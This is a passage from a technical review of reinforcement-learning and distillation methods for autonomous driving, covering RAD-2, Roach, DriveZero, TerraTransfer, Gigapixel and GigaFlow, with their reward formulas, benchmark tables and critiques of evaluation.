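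The generator is a diffusion planner, which turns different samples of random noise into different paths. It learned by imitation from about 50,000 hours of human driving, compared with 2,000 for RAD. Gao and colleagues chose not to apply the reward directly to whole paths, because a path consists of many numbers and it is hard to tell from a single score for a drive which of them to change. The discriminator outputs only one number per path, which makes it easier to train.

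#### Simulation without images

RAD rendered new camera images from Gaussian splats whenever its car moved off the recorded path. RAD-2 does most of its training in a simulator called BEV-Warp ("BEV" stands for bird's-eye view), which doesn't render new images. As in RAD, the perception layers produce a map of features. BEV-Warp then moves this map to match the simulated car's position. If the simulated car is a metre to the left of where the recording car was, the simulator shifts the map a metre to the right. If the car has turned, the simulator rotates the map. In a published example, the car is about 11 metres from its recorded position, and the perception layers still place the lanes and vehicles correctly.

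Shifting a map takes much less computation than rendering images from several cameras, so RAD-2 could train on 20,000 clips, about five times the number of scenes RAD had. But the shifted map can't show a cyclist whom a van hid from the recording car. Other road users are part of the map, so they keep to their recorded movements. The perception layers never process images from unfamiliar angles, so this training can't expose or correct the mistakes they would make on such images. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for policies that use such a map.

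#### Comparing four attempts at the same clip

The safety reward depends on the worst moment of a drive:

$$r_{\text{coll}}=\min_t\,(T_t-T_{\max})$$

$T_t$ is the time until the car would hit something if it continued as projected from moment $t$, capped at $T_{\max}$. Another reward is for progress, which the main rewards in BC-SAC and RAD left out. It is highest when the car travels 1.05 to 1.10 times a reference distance taken from the human's drive.

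RAD-2 trains the discriminator with a version of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that researchers first developed for language models. The policy attempts the same clip several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. RAD-2 uses groups of four. Suppose $T_{\max}$ is two seconds and the safety rewards are −2, −1, −1 and 0. The first attempt ended in a crash, the next two came within a second of one, and the last always stayed at least two seconds away. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. PPO's clipped update then makes the discriminator more likely to choose the paths from the last attempt and less likely to choose those from the first. The middle two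 have no effect. Because RAD-2 compares each attempt with the others in its group, it doesn't need the value network that RAD used to predict how well a drive should go.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. If the rewards were −2, −2, −2 and −1.9, the last attempt would get an advantage of 1.73 despite being only marginally safer than the others. RAD-2 therefore discards clips in which the rewards barely vary. In a trial of the discriminator alone, this left the collision rate almost unchanged but raised the share of clips in which the car covered the full reference distance from 66% to 73%.

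All the choices in an attempt get the same advantage, including any bad choices in a good drive. To make it clearer which choices deserve credit, the car follows each chosen path for eight time steps in training before it chooses again. The number of steps seems to matter little for safety, since collision rates ranged only from 0.324 to 0.355 when Gao and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

#### Slowing down and speeding up the paths

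The generator learns to reproduce edited versions of the paths the car followed. If a collision was close, the program reduces the distance covered by a fixed ratio but keeps the car on the same line. For illustration, a plan to cover 40 metres round a bend might become a plan to cover 32 metres of the same bend. If the car was falling behind the human and there was no danger, the program increases the distance.

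This is closer to DAgger than to ordinary reinforcement learning, with a simple rule in place of the expert. The generator gets about one update for every eight discriminator updates, so the list of paths changes slowly while the discriminator learns to evaluate them.

### What each part contributed

Gao and colleagues tested RAD-2 in BEV-Warp on 512 risky clips and another 512 chosen because the imitated policy had made slow progress. They held all of these clips out of training, but did not hold out whole cities or kinds of weather. The collision figures below are for the risky clips. The last column gives the share of slow-progress clips in which the car covered the full reference distance.

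| Training after imitation | Collision rate | At-fault collision rate | Full distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.264 | 0.516 |
| Speed edits to the generator | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.391 |
| Speed edits and further imitation | 0.403 | 0.197 | 0.527 |
| Discriminator only | 0.337 | 0.166 | 0.728 |
| All three (RAD-2) | 0.234 | 0.092 | 0.736 |

The full method cut the collision rate by 56% and the at-fault rate by 65%. Because it started from the same imitated generator, this comparison is cleaner than one between whole systems with different planners.

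Training the discriminator to choose among plans, without changing the generator, accounts for about two thirds of the reduction in collisions. Editing the generator's speeds reduced collisions even more, but the car often fell short of the reference distance. Further imitation restored progress but undid nearly half of the safety gain, although Gao and colleagues describe that gain as maintained. Adding the discriminator made the car both safer and faster. The discriminator can pick a slow path when there is danger and a fast one otherwise, whereas the speed edits seem to have made the generator more cautious overall.

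The choice of clips somewhat favours RAD-2. Gao and colleagues ran the imitated generator on a large collection and kept clips where it did badly, so it was bound to score poorly on the test. But three other imitation planners, which played no part in the selection, collided in 56% to 59% of the risky clips, so the clips are hard for other policies too. The result also depends on the number of attempts per group. The collision rate was 0.234 with four attempts, 0.313 with two and 0.291 with eight. Gao and colleagues evidently compared these settings on the test clips, which makes 0.234 slightly optimistic.

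RAD-2 also drove in the 256 reconstructed test scenes from *Senna-2*, after its discriminator had trained further on that simulator's training scenes. ResAD is an imitation policy with the same type of planner as RAD-2's generator. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the car always stayed more than two seconds from a collision.

| Policy | Collision rate | At-fault collision rate | More than two seconds away |
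|---|---|---|---|
| ResAD (imitation) | 0.509 | 0.288 | 0.399 |
| RAD | 0.281 | 0.113 | 0.543 |
| Senna-2 | 0.269 | 0.077 | 0.565 |
| RAD-2 | 0.250 | 0.078 | 0.644 |

RAD-2 again had about half the collision rate of the imitation policy, but its lead over the other policies trained with rewards is small. The rates correspond to collisions in 64 scenes for RAD-2, 69 for Senna-2 and 72 for RAD, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The improvement in safety margins is larger, but it may be partly because RAD-2 probably had five times as much driving to learn from. *Senna-2* trained its policies on about 10,000 hours of driving, and its figures for the older methods are identical to those in *RAD-2*.

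There is little evidence from real vehicles. Gao and colleagues report that RAD-2 improved perceived safety and smoothness in complex city traffic, but they give no figures for distance, takeovers or collisions. In June 2026 Horizon Robotics released HSD V2.0, a driver-assistance system for production cars that also uses end-to-end reinforcement learning. The company claims a 56% increase in the distance driven without a takeover, according to IT之家's *地平线发布辅助驾驶系统HSD V2.0* (2026). Nothing in the announcement connects the system to RAD-2, so the claim isn't evidence of how RAD-2 performs on the road.

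### When the right path is not on the list

Choosing among imitated paths seems to keep the driving close to a human's. In an open-loop test, RAD-2's planned endpoint was on average 0.55 metres from the human's, compared with 0.63 metres for ResAD. By contrast, reinforcement learning moved Senna-2's plans slightly further from the human's.

The case for stability is less direct, because Gao and colleagues' ablations don't include a diffusion planner trained on the reward alone. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *CLOVER*, which has a similar generator and scorer. Their method scores paths in recorded scenes without driving them, so it isn't reinforcement learning. Its NAVSIM score reached 94.5 out of 100 when they alternated cautious updates between the two networks, but collapsed to below 10 when they updated both together.

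They also measured how much a limited list of paths lowers the score. Before their additional training, the generator proposed 64 paths per scene. The path the scorer chose had an average NAVSIM score of 0.937 out of 1, while the best path on the list averaged 0.993. Only about a tenth of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore came from missing paths. The rest came from choosing the wrong one, so on this benchmark a better scorer would help far more than a longer list.

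Missing paths probably matter more in closed-loop driving. Each NAVSIM scene in this test starts from a position that a human driver reached, where an imitation policy is likely to propose something sensible. A car that has been making its own decisions may be badly placed, as CIMRL's was when its goal points landed off the road. When Gao and colleagues trained only RAD-2's discriminator, additional simulated driving brought little further improvement, which they attribute to the fixed generator. Drawing more paths from the same generator mostly produces more of the same manoeuvres. Raising the number of candidates from 32 to 128 at test time increased the share of drives that covered the full distance from 74% to 81%, but the collision rate stayed at 0.234.

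RAD-2's updates ease this limit only for speed. If the generator always brakes too late behind a lorry, the edited paths can teach it to brake earlier and harder than the recordings taught it to. Many collisions happen this way, which explains why the speed edits alone helped so much. *Senna-2* also uses reinforcement learning to shorten or lengthen its planned paths, which cut its at-fault rate from 0.118 to 0.077.

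But if a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, the only escape may be a swerve, and changing the speed along a straight path never produces one. The discriminator can still make better use of the sideways manoeuvres that the generator can already produce. In one published example, a vehicle merges ahead and the imitation policy slows down behind it, while RAD-2 changes lanes and passes. The speed edits can't have created that lane change, so the generator must have learned it from human drivers, who change lanes often but seldom make emergency swerves.

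Adding sideways alternatives to the training data is a more direct remedy. Ang and colleagues generated paths with different lateral positions and speeds, filtered out the bad ones with a rule-based evaluator, and trained the generator to cover the rest. The average distance between its proposals rose from 1.8 to 6.0 metres, and the best proposal's score improved from 0.993 to 0.998. But the average quality fell because the list also contained more bad paths, and it rose above its original level only after further training of both networks. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) similarly adds alternatives, matching each to a different proposal so that the proposals don't all collapse onto the human's path. It also keeps an archive of good and bad paths for training the scorer, which would otherwise train on fewer failures as the generator improved.

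## Copying a driver trained by reinforcement learning: Roach and DriveZero

Unlike RAD-2's generator, a policy that learns from rewards alone can try any manoeuvre, including the emergency swerves that human drivers seldom make. But training such a policy directly on camera images is slow, because each of its many millions of attempts needs new images and a pass through a large vision network. Several teams therefore use distillation, in which they train a small privileged policy on rewards and then train a camera policy to copy it.

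### Why a program makes a better coach

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, tried this order in CARLA with a teacher called Roach ("RL coach"). They argue that even people who drive well make poor coaches, because they struggle to label the situations that DAgger collects. Roach can label them all because its input is available at every moment of a simulated drive, including after the student has drifted towards the kerb.

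That input is a stack of simple overhead images that the simulator draws from its exact state. They show the drivable road, route, lane lines, traffic lights, stop signs, and recent positions of vehicles and pedestrians. Roach learned from these images using PPO, without demonstrations, in about a week on one machine.

With plain PPO, the car got stuck standing still, because that earned more reward than anything else it had found. Zhang and colleagues added a training term similar to RAD's auxiliary terms. When a drive ended in a collision or at a red light, the term pushed the actions of the last ten seconds towards slowing down, and when the car had been blocked, it pushed them towards accelerating. Representing the actions with a Beta distribution also helped a great deal. With this change, some runs succeeded without the extra term, but others still collapsed.

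CARLA's built-in autopilot is also a program, so it can label any situation. But it follows hand-written rules and often waits so long at a junction that it misses the green light and then crosses on red.

### What the student copies besides the action

The autopilot gives one action for each situation, while Roach gives a probability curve for steering and another for acceleration. The steering curve might have a narrow peak on an empty straight road, and the acceleration curve might be broad at an amber light. A student that matches the whole curve learns how much each choice matters.

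The student can also copy Roach's value estimate, which falls in dangerous situations, and its internal features, the 256 numbers the network computes just before choosing an action. These features are the same in rain and sunshine because the overhead images don't show weather. A student that learns to produce them from camera images has to learn to ignore the weather.

Copying an expert's features helps only if the student has the information those features contain. Roach's features include information about the route, but in the first version of the NoCrash student, the part of the network that had to match them received only the camera image and the speed. Copying the features made that student worse. It helped once that part of the network also received the navigation command. Nguyen and colleagues later called this kind of mismatch between expert and student an "intent asymmetry".

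The table shows results in a held-out town and held-out weather, with fairly busy traffic. Every student had five rounds of DAgger.

| Driver | Success (%) | Driving score | Red lights run per km | Times blocked per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student copying the autopilot's actions | 31 | 43 | 3.33 | 19.4 |
| Student copying Roach's actions | 57 | 66 | 1.40 | 2.82 |
| Student copying Roach's action curves | 74 | 79 | 0.68 | 3.39 |
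| Student copying curves and features | 87 | 88 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| The autopilot itself | 91 | 79 | 1.93 | 0.18 |
| Roach itself | 95 | 96 | 0.16 | 0 |

A better expert and a richer signal contributed about equally to the driving score, 23 points and 22 points.

In dense traffic in the new town and weather, Roach's best student completed 78% of routes, while the autopilot's student completed 28%. The experts performed almost equally well under those conditions, with Roach completing 83% and the autopilot 81%. An expert's own driving performance is evidently a poor predictor of how well a student will drive after copying it, as the LEAD experiments also showed four years later.

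A rendering fault contributed to the 28%. This version of CARLA drew puddles after rain incorrectly, and the autopilot's student kept stopping at the reflections. But the gap was nearly as large (78% against 32%) in the new town with familiar weather, where that fault should not matter. In the training town and weather there was no such gap (86% against 88%), so the benefit was entirely in generalisation.

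Zhang and colleagues trained Roach on six CARLA maps, including the "new" town where the students were tested. The students' data came only from the training town, so their test was still fair.

### Xiaomi's teacher and its reward

Roach worked in a game engine, while *DriveZero* (2026) applies the same order of training to recordings of real streets. The electric-car division of the Chinese company Xiaomi published this technical report in September. DriveZero's teacher, DriveRL, has only 5.7 million parameters. It receives the recent positions of up to 95 other road users, a map with the state of the traffic lights, and two goal points. It starts from random parameters and learns by PPO.

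The reward for each decision is

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\Big)$$

The penalty $h_t$ is −1 for a collision. For leaving the road, it starts from −2 and depends on speed. Either event ends the drive and changes $d_t$ from 0 to 1. The car receives the bonus $g_t$ of 0.5 only the first time it comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure whether the car keeps to its lane, follows the centre line, stays clear of kerbs, moves smoothly, keeps a safe time to collision and respects the speed limit. A drive lasts 110 decisions, or 22 seconds, so perfect driving earns a total of 1 from this last term.

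Suppose a car is perfect on four of the six scores but gets 0.5 for comfort and 0.8 for time to collision. The product is 0.4, whereas the average would be 0.88, so good lane-keeping can't make up for driving too close. A car standing still in the middle of its lane could do well on all six scores, so the goal bonus is the main reason to move.

Xiaomi's engineers started the simulated drives from 922,703 recorded scenes in nuPlan. In half of the simulated worlds, the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion, and in the other half, most of them react according to the Intelligent Driver Model. Because hard braking is rare in the recordings, the simulator also makes a few of the vehicles ahead brake suddenly to a stop. Training ran 196,608 worlds at once on 96 processors and took 21 hours. Based on the report's settings, that is about 52 billion decisions, or more than 300 years of driving.

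Road users who enter later in a recording could appear on top of the teacher's car if it has left the human's path. The simulator therefore adds them only while the car is within 5 metres and 20 degrees of where the human was at that moment. As a result, the teacher meets less new traffic the further it departs from the human's drive.

### Scores against replayed human driving

The nuPlan benchmark scores 15-second closed-loop drives from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, rule-following and comfort. The "human" in this table is the recorded drive, played back unchanged.

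| Test set | Human, log replay | DriveRL, log replay | Human, reactive traffic | DriveRL, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 95.16 | 80.32 | 94.25 |
| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 89.97 | 68.80 | 89.18 |
| Test14-random | 94.03 | 94.50 | 75.86 | 95.00 |

DriveRL's large margins over the human's recorded drive in reactive traffic mean little, because the other cars no longer do what they did around the human and the recording can't adjust to them. Log replay is the fair comparison, and there DriveRL leads by between half a point and four points. Even that lead is only in the score from this particular formula, which leaves out red lights.

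DriveRL's reward also ignores red lights. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi's engineers added a red-light term to the reward of an otherwise similar policy. The share of scenes in which the policy ran a light that the human had obeyed fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. All six nuPlan scores, which don't penalize running red lights, also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. The teacher whose results are reported was trained without the term.

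### From the teacher's path to camera images

The student, also called DriveZero, sees four camera images, its own motion and a command such as "turn left". For each recorded moment, the frozen teacher takes over from the human's position and drives for four seconds while everyone else follows the log. Its path becomes the student's training target. The student proposes 64 paths, and training moves only the closest one towards the teacher's:

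$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}=\min_{m}\ \text{dist}(\hat\tau_m,\tau^{T})$$

Here $\hat\tau_m$ is the student's $m$-th path and $\tau^{T}$ is the teacher's. The other 63 paths can represent other manoeuvres. A second part of the network learns to predict each path's results on the components of the NAVSIM score, and the car follows the path with the highest predicted score.

The teacher can also demonstrate routes that the human driver didn't take in the recordings. If the human went straight on at a junction, Xiaomi's engineers can give the teacher a goal in the side street and record how it turns. The student then gets the same images with a different command and path. The engineers call this goal augmentation.

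On NAVSIM's ordinary test, the student and the human drivers both scored 94.8, but with different component scores. Adding 237,000 simulated scenes to the student's training raised its score to 95.3.

| Driver | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Safe time to collision | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveRL (exact positions) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
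| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero with simulated scenes | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

The student made more progress than the humans, but few people would say it drove as well, because it had collisions, off-road events and close approaches that the humans didn't.

The fairest measure of the teacher's contribution is an ablation with a smaller vision network and no simulated scenes. A student that copied the human paths scored 93.92, and one that copied the teacher's paths scored 93.61. Adding goal augmentation raised the second student's score to 94.41, above the first's. The teacher was therefore useful mainly because it could demonstrate manoeuvres that the human had not made. The differences are under one point, and *DriveZero* gives one result for each setting, so even the order of the scores is somewhat uncertain.

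The same ablation casts doubt on the idea that the student made more progress than the humans because it had a better teacher. A student trained on the human paths made just as much progress (92.0, against 87.5 for the humans themselves). Both students use the scoring network, which learned from NAVSIM's formula to give higher scores to paths that cover more ground.

Xiaomi retrained the teacher, DriveRL, on the company's own recordings using self-play, in which copies of the policy also drive some of the surrounding vehicles. The retrained version has controlled a small fleet of cars in real traffic, with the cars' perception software supplying the positions and the map. The report mentions a demonstration on a crowded city street but gives no distances or takeover rates, and it describes no road test of the camera student.

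### How much the human recordings still supply

Xiaomi describes the whole system as learning without human demonstrations. This is true in the narrow sense that no part of the training compares the car's path with the human's, but the recordings supply the starting positions, the streets and much of the traffic.

They also supply the teacher's goals, which in training are one or two places that the human driver reached later in the same recording. Half the time, the program moves these points onto a nearby lane. The 0.5 bonus therefore rewards the teacher for ending up where the human went, or close to it. The teacher has to find its own path and speed, but the human's route already determines which way to turn and often which lane to be in. On the road and in the nuPlan tests, the goals come from the planned route instead.

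The teacher evidently relies on having a nearby point to aim for. In a separate trial, the average nuPlan score was 91.9 with the usual mixture of goals and 89.2 when training and testing used only the more distant goal.

The student also depends on the recordings because all its real images show the road from places where a human had driven the car.

### The shift that remains

Navhard, the difficult test in NAVSIM's second version, has a first stage of 244 real scenes and a second stage of 4,164 rendered ones that start from perturbed positions. Cao and colleagues matched each new start to a recorded human movement so that its speed and heading would be plausible. The second version's score also covers red lights, wrong-way driving and lane-keeping, and it does not penalize a fault that the human driver also committed.

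*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test for its own student, Gigapixel, and for DrivoR, a camera policy of similar design that copies human paths.

| Policy | Recorded positions | Perturbed positions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveRL (exact positions) | 84.1 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| DriveZero | 84.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| DriveZero with simulated scenes | 82.3 | 69.1 | 57.1 |
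| DrivoR (human paths) | 80.9 | 59.4 | 48.3 |
| DrivoR with simulated scenes | 84.2 | 64.6 | 54.7 |
| Gigapixel | 77.8 | 63.5 | 50.1 |

DriveZero's score falls from 84.1 to 60.8 when the car starts somewhere the human didn't. Its teacher learned to recover from such positions, but the student copied only the four seconds of driving that followed each position the human had been in, and it never had to deal with the results of its own plans. Copying the teacher therefore reintroduces the covariate shift of ordinary behaviour cloning.

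The student accounts for only part of the drop. DriveRL also loses 19 points, although it trained in closed loop and needs no images. A car that starts two metres off centre can hardly score well for lane-keeping under any policy. The safety scores are more informative. DriveZero's score for staying on the road falls from 98.9 to 89.2, and its collision score from 98.7 to 90.5.

The simulated scenes fix much of this. *SimScale* (2025) produced them by moving the car in recorded scenes onto other plausible paths, keeping its heading within 20 degrees of the original. DriveRL then drove from these new positions, and its paths became targets for the student. The score from perturbed positions rose to 69.1, with 95.6 for staying on the road and 94.6 for avoiding collisions. The score from recorded positions fell by 1.8 points.

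This is close to DAgger, except that the engineers chose the unfamiliar positions in advance, so those positions may not match the ones the student's own mistakes would lead to. The scenes themselves probably account for a good part of the gain, because they also raised DrivoR's score from perturbed positions by 5.2 points, compared with 8.3 for DriveZero. Since navhard's second stage consists of rendered images, some of the improvement may also come from adapting to rendering.

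The teacher and student also have different inputs, which may matter here. DriveRL receives almost a second of everyone's past movement, while the student receives only the current images and has to infer from them whether the van ahead is braking.

### A student that practises: Gigapixel

Rowe and colleagues let the camera student drive during training. To make this practical, their simulator, also called Gigapixel, draws a very plain world where vehicles are blue boxes, lane lines are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. It can run 50,000 agent steps a second on one graphics processor, and it draws images about a thousand times faster than HUGSIM, a simulator built on Gaussian splats.

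In DriveZero, a small privileged teacher first learns by reinforcement learning in self-play, following a method called GigaFlow. The student then takes over every vehicle in the scene. In each situation the student reaches, the program copies the simulator, lets the teacher drive in the copy for four seconds, and uses that path as the label. The teacher chooses the actions at the start of the student's training, and its share falls steadily to zero. This is DAgger with many learners at once, and it produces encounters that one learner among recorded cars would miss. In a trial with a small network, the student reached a modest level of driving in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images.

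The student then has to learn to interpret real camera images. Rowe and colleagues paired each real camera frame with a plain drawing of the same moment. They froze the planning part of the network and trained the perception part until a real frame produced the same internal features as its drawing.

DriveZero's ablation on HUGSIM gives the best evidence that the student's own practice matters. HUGSIM runs closed-loop drives through reconstructed streets, and its score multiplies driving quality by the share of the route completed. A simple version of the student scored 18.6 out of 100 after cloning alone in the plain world, 30.1 after DAgger with a single learner and 33.2 after DAgger in self-play. All three went through the same adaptation to real images.

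The Navhard results support the same conclusion. Gigapixel's score drops 14 points between recorded and perturbed positions, while DriveZero's drops 23. Gigapixel also scores higher from perturbed positions (63.5 against 60.8), despite using smaller images. With the simulated scenes, however, DriveZero scores higher than Gigapixel without any practice. For errors of up to two metres, a large enough set of prepared examples seems to work at least as well as practice.

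Longer drives are harder for all of them. HUGSIM's scenes come from different datasets than the students' training images, with different cameras and mostly different places. Gigapixel scored 38.5 on HUGSIM and DriveZero scored 39.4. The version of DriveZero with the simulated scenes, which beat the human score on NAVSIM, scored 46.6 and completed 54.5% of a route on average. Some of HUGSIM's scenes contain cars programmed to cause a collision, so a perfect score isn't realistic, but this version still completed only about a third of a route on the hard level, which is one below the most extreme.

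Gigapixel's student often gets stuck in the most hostile scenes because it gives way. Rowe and colleagues found that DrivoR does better there by driving fast enough to get past the attackers. When DrivoR collided, its average speed was 5.3 metres a second, compared with 2.0 for Gigapixel.

### Keeping the teacher's planner: TerraTransfer

DriveZero's student has to learn planning from scratch from examples of the teacher's paths, whereas *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the teacher's planner and replaces only its perception module. The teacher learned by self-play on nuPlan's maps, with random starting positions and with goals that the program picked 20 to 100 metres along the lanes. Of the systems described here that train on maps of real streets, it relies least on human drivers, since neither its traffic nor its goals come from recordings.

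The teacher condenses the road layout into 64 numbers and the surrounding traffic into another 64, and its planner uses these and the car's own state. Xiong and colleagues froze the planner and trained two small adapters on top of an existing vision network to produce the two sets of numbers from a camera image. They trained the adapters on 1.83 million frames (about 51 hours of driving), each paired with the positions of everything in the scene.

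Two losses guide the adapters. One compares the actions that the planner chooses from the student's numbers and from the teacher's. The other compares relations between scenes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{struct}}=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(S_{ij}-\hat S_{ij}\big)^2$$

$\hat S_{ij}$ measures how similar the teacher's numbers are for scenes $i$ and $j$ in a batch of $B$ scenes, and $S_{ij}$ does the same for the student's. If the teacher's numbers for two junctions are nearly alike, the student's should be too. The comparison uses only the 9 directions for the road and 13 for the traffic that contain most of the variation in the teacher's numbers. Each loss alone gave a HUGSIM score of about 0.31 out of 1, and the two together gave 0.49. Comparing all 64 directions lowered the combined score to 0.44.

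The teacher, which was given exact positions, scored 0.52 on the same 88 scenes, so switching to cameras lowered the score only slightly. The frames came from nuPlan and the test scenes from another dataset, nuScenes, so the test involved unfamiliar places and unfamiliar cameras. These scores can't be compared with DriveZero's 46.6, because Xiong and colleagues used fewer scenes and changed the scoring to use the path the car drove instead of the path it planned.

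Like DriveZero's student, this one never drives during training. But its planner recovered from many mistakes during self-play, and the frozen network retains what it learned from them. If the student drifts off course, it only has to recognise where it is.

The frames needn't show good driving either, because the teacher labels each scene regardless of what the recording car did next. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the human recordings with an equal number of frames from a car that took random actions, the score fell only from 0.49 to 0.445. But they collected the random frames in HUGSIM itself, so those images resembled the test images, which may have hidden part of the drop.

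A planner trained in a simulator that represents road users only as boxes also doesn't learn to react to brake lights or hand signals, and adding camera images doesn't by itself teach it to. Xiong and colleagues add that their planner got little practice with pedestrians and cyclists, and that their simulator only partly supported junctions with traffic lights. They plan to teach the visual cues by fine-tuning on real-world data.

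## Learning without human demonstrations: GigaFlow

TerraTransfer's teacher learned to drive by self-play, without any human driving to copy. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple had already used self-play at a far larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their system, GigaFlow, trains without recordings, even for starting positions or traffic, so its results show how well a policy can drive without demonstrations.

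### Traffic made of copies

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the vehicles, and every copy's experience trains the same network. Early in training, the copies crash constantly. As they improve, each one faces more competent traffic, and difficult situations such as merging into a dense queue arise without anyone designing them.

GigaFlow simulates 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. Its streets come from eight CARLA maps, which the program stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants. Each road user starts at a random place and heads for a random destination. It receives the map, the traffic lights, and the positions, sizes and speeds of the 20 nearest others, but not their destinations. The same policy also controls pedestrians and cyclists. *SHRED* (2026) points out that they follow the same equations of motion as the cars.

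A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on eight A100 processors and costs less than $8,000 at the cloud prices the researchers cite.

Most of that driving is uneventful, so the program discards decisions that turned out almost exactly as the critic predicted. These make up about 80% of the total, and discarding them more than doubled the training speed. Some skills still developed late in training. In one test, road closures force three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights, and the policy did this reliably only after the full trillion decisions.

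### Rewards with random weights

In the BC-SAC and RAD experiments, training on reward alone did worse than the mixture, but those rewards left progress to imitation. GigaFlow's reward includes it. A road user earns 1 for reaching each waypoint or its destination, and a collision at speed $v$ (in metres a second) earns

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha_{\text{collision}}+0.1\,|v|)$$

Other terms penalise leaving the road, crossing a stop line on red, harsh acceleration and reversing, and encourage driving along the middle of a lane.

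For each road user, the program draws most of the weights at random. The collision weight $\alpha_{\text{collision}}$ lies between 0 and 3, so for a crash at 10 metres a second the most careful driver loses 4 points and the most reckless loses 1, which is the reward for reaching one waypoint. Some drivers run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy receives its own weights but not anyone else's, so it can't assume that a car approaching a red light will stop. The program also makes up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. After training, engineers can set the weights to get a careful driver.

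Even with this simple reward, discounting can make it worthwhile to run a long red light. GigaFlow's discount factor is 0.999 per decision, with 0.3 seconds between decisions. Suppose a driver has one waypoint left to reach and the penalty for running a red light is 0.1. Waiting ten seconds reduces the discounted value of reaching the waypoint by about 0.03, and waiting a minute reduces it by about 0.18, so the driver would stop for a short red light and run a long one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training. The policy still waited at much longer ones in the benchmarks.

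### Where reward-only policies beat imitation

They tested GigaFlow "zero-shot", without training it on the benchmarks' data. Two other policies trained without imitation can be compared with it on nuPlan. *CaRL* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, with deliberately simple rewards. In *TerraZero* (2026), Wu, Rangesh and colleagues adapted GigaFlow's approach at Applied Intuition, an autonomous-vehicle software company. OpenGigaflow, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, is another reproduction.

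TerraZero uses real street maps from driving datasets but not the recorded driving. Its engineers add scripted hazards, including construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. The nuPlan version has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on 16 A100 GPUs.

The table shows results with reactive traffic on Val14, the nuPlan test set on which DriveZero's teacher scored 94.25. All scores are out of 100.

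| Planner | How it learned | Score | No at-fault collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.73 | 93.07 | 85.88 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.37 | not reported | not reported |
| FlowDrive with a rule-based scorer | Imitation and rules | 92.96 | not reported | not reported |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.13 | 97.90 | 90.26 |
| CaRL | Reward | 90.60 | 97.05 | 91.30 |
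| GigaFlow | Reward, self-play | 93.8 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
| TerraZero | Reward, self-play | 94.19 | 99.02 | 92.91 |

All three reward-trained policies beat the best pure imitation planner by at least five points. Both groups work from object positions and maps, so better inputs don't explain the difference. But the reward-trained policies were trained in closed loop rather than on fixed recordings, and MGAIL showed that closed-loop training alone can prevent many collisions. Adding a rule-based scorer to FlowDrive also closes most of the gap.

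TerraZero scores slightly higher than GigaFlow, but it trained on nuPlan's own maps, while GigaFlow trained on no real streets. GigaFlow's score is therefore stronger evidence of how well a policy handles unfamiliar layouts.

In Waymax, the simulator for Waymo's public recordings, GigaFlow collided in 0.43% of 44,097 scenes and left the road in 0.43%. A cloned policy collided in 4.59% and left the road in 1.11%. On the original Longest6 routes in CARLA, GigaFlow scored 92 and a rule-based expert with privileged information scored 83. But GigaFlow had trained on CARLA's maps, so its score there is weak evidence of how well it drives on new roads.

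InterPlan adds roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes. On InterPlan's 80 official scenes, TerraZero scored 70.87, compared with 36.96 for FlowDrive and 63.66 for the best rule-based planner. On a larger set of 335 scenes, its lead over the best imitation planner was smaller, with scores of 71.31 and 61.82. These hazards are rare in human recordings, but TerraZero was trained on scripted versions of them. Wu and colleagues also set the policy's reward weights for each benchmark, which may have helped a little.

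### Three million kilometres between incidents

GigaFlow's policy averages more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between collisions or off-road events. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

The two figures measure different things. In the GigaFlow test, all 50 vehicles in each world were copies of the policy, set to drive safely, on the maps used in training. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, used CARLA's normal traffic lights, and made each vehicle appear slightly larger to the others. The result shows that the copies coordinate extremely well, but it can't be used to predict how often one would crash among people.

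### A reproduction that fell short

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to train a similar policy for the Estonian city of Tartu. They used a map with 436 km of lanes and trained two small networks, each for 8 to 10 days on a single B200 processor. On Longest6, their better policy scored 23, against GigaFlow's 92.

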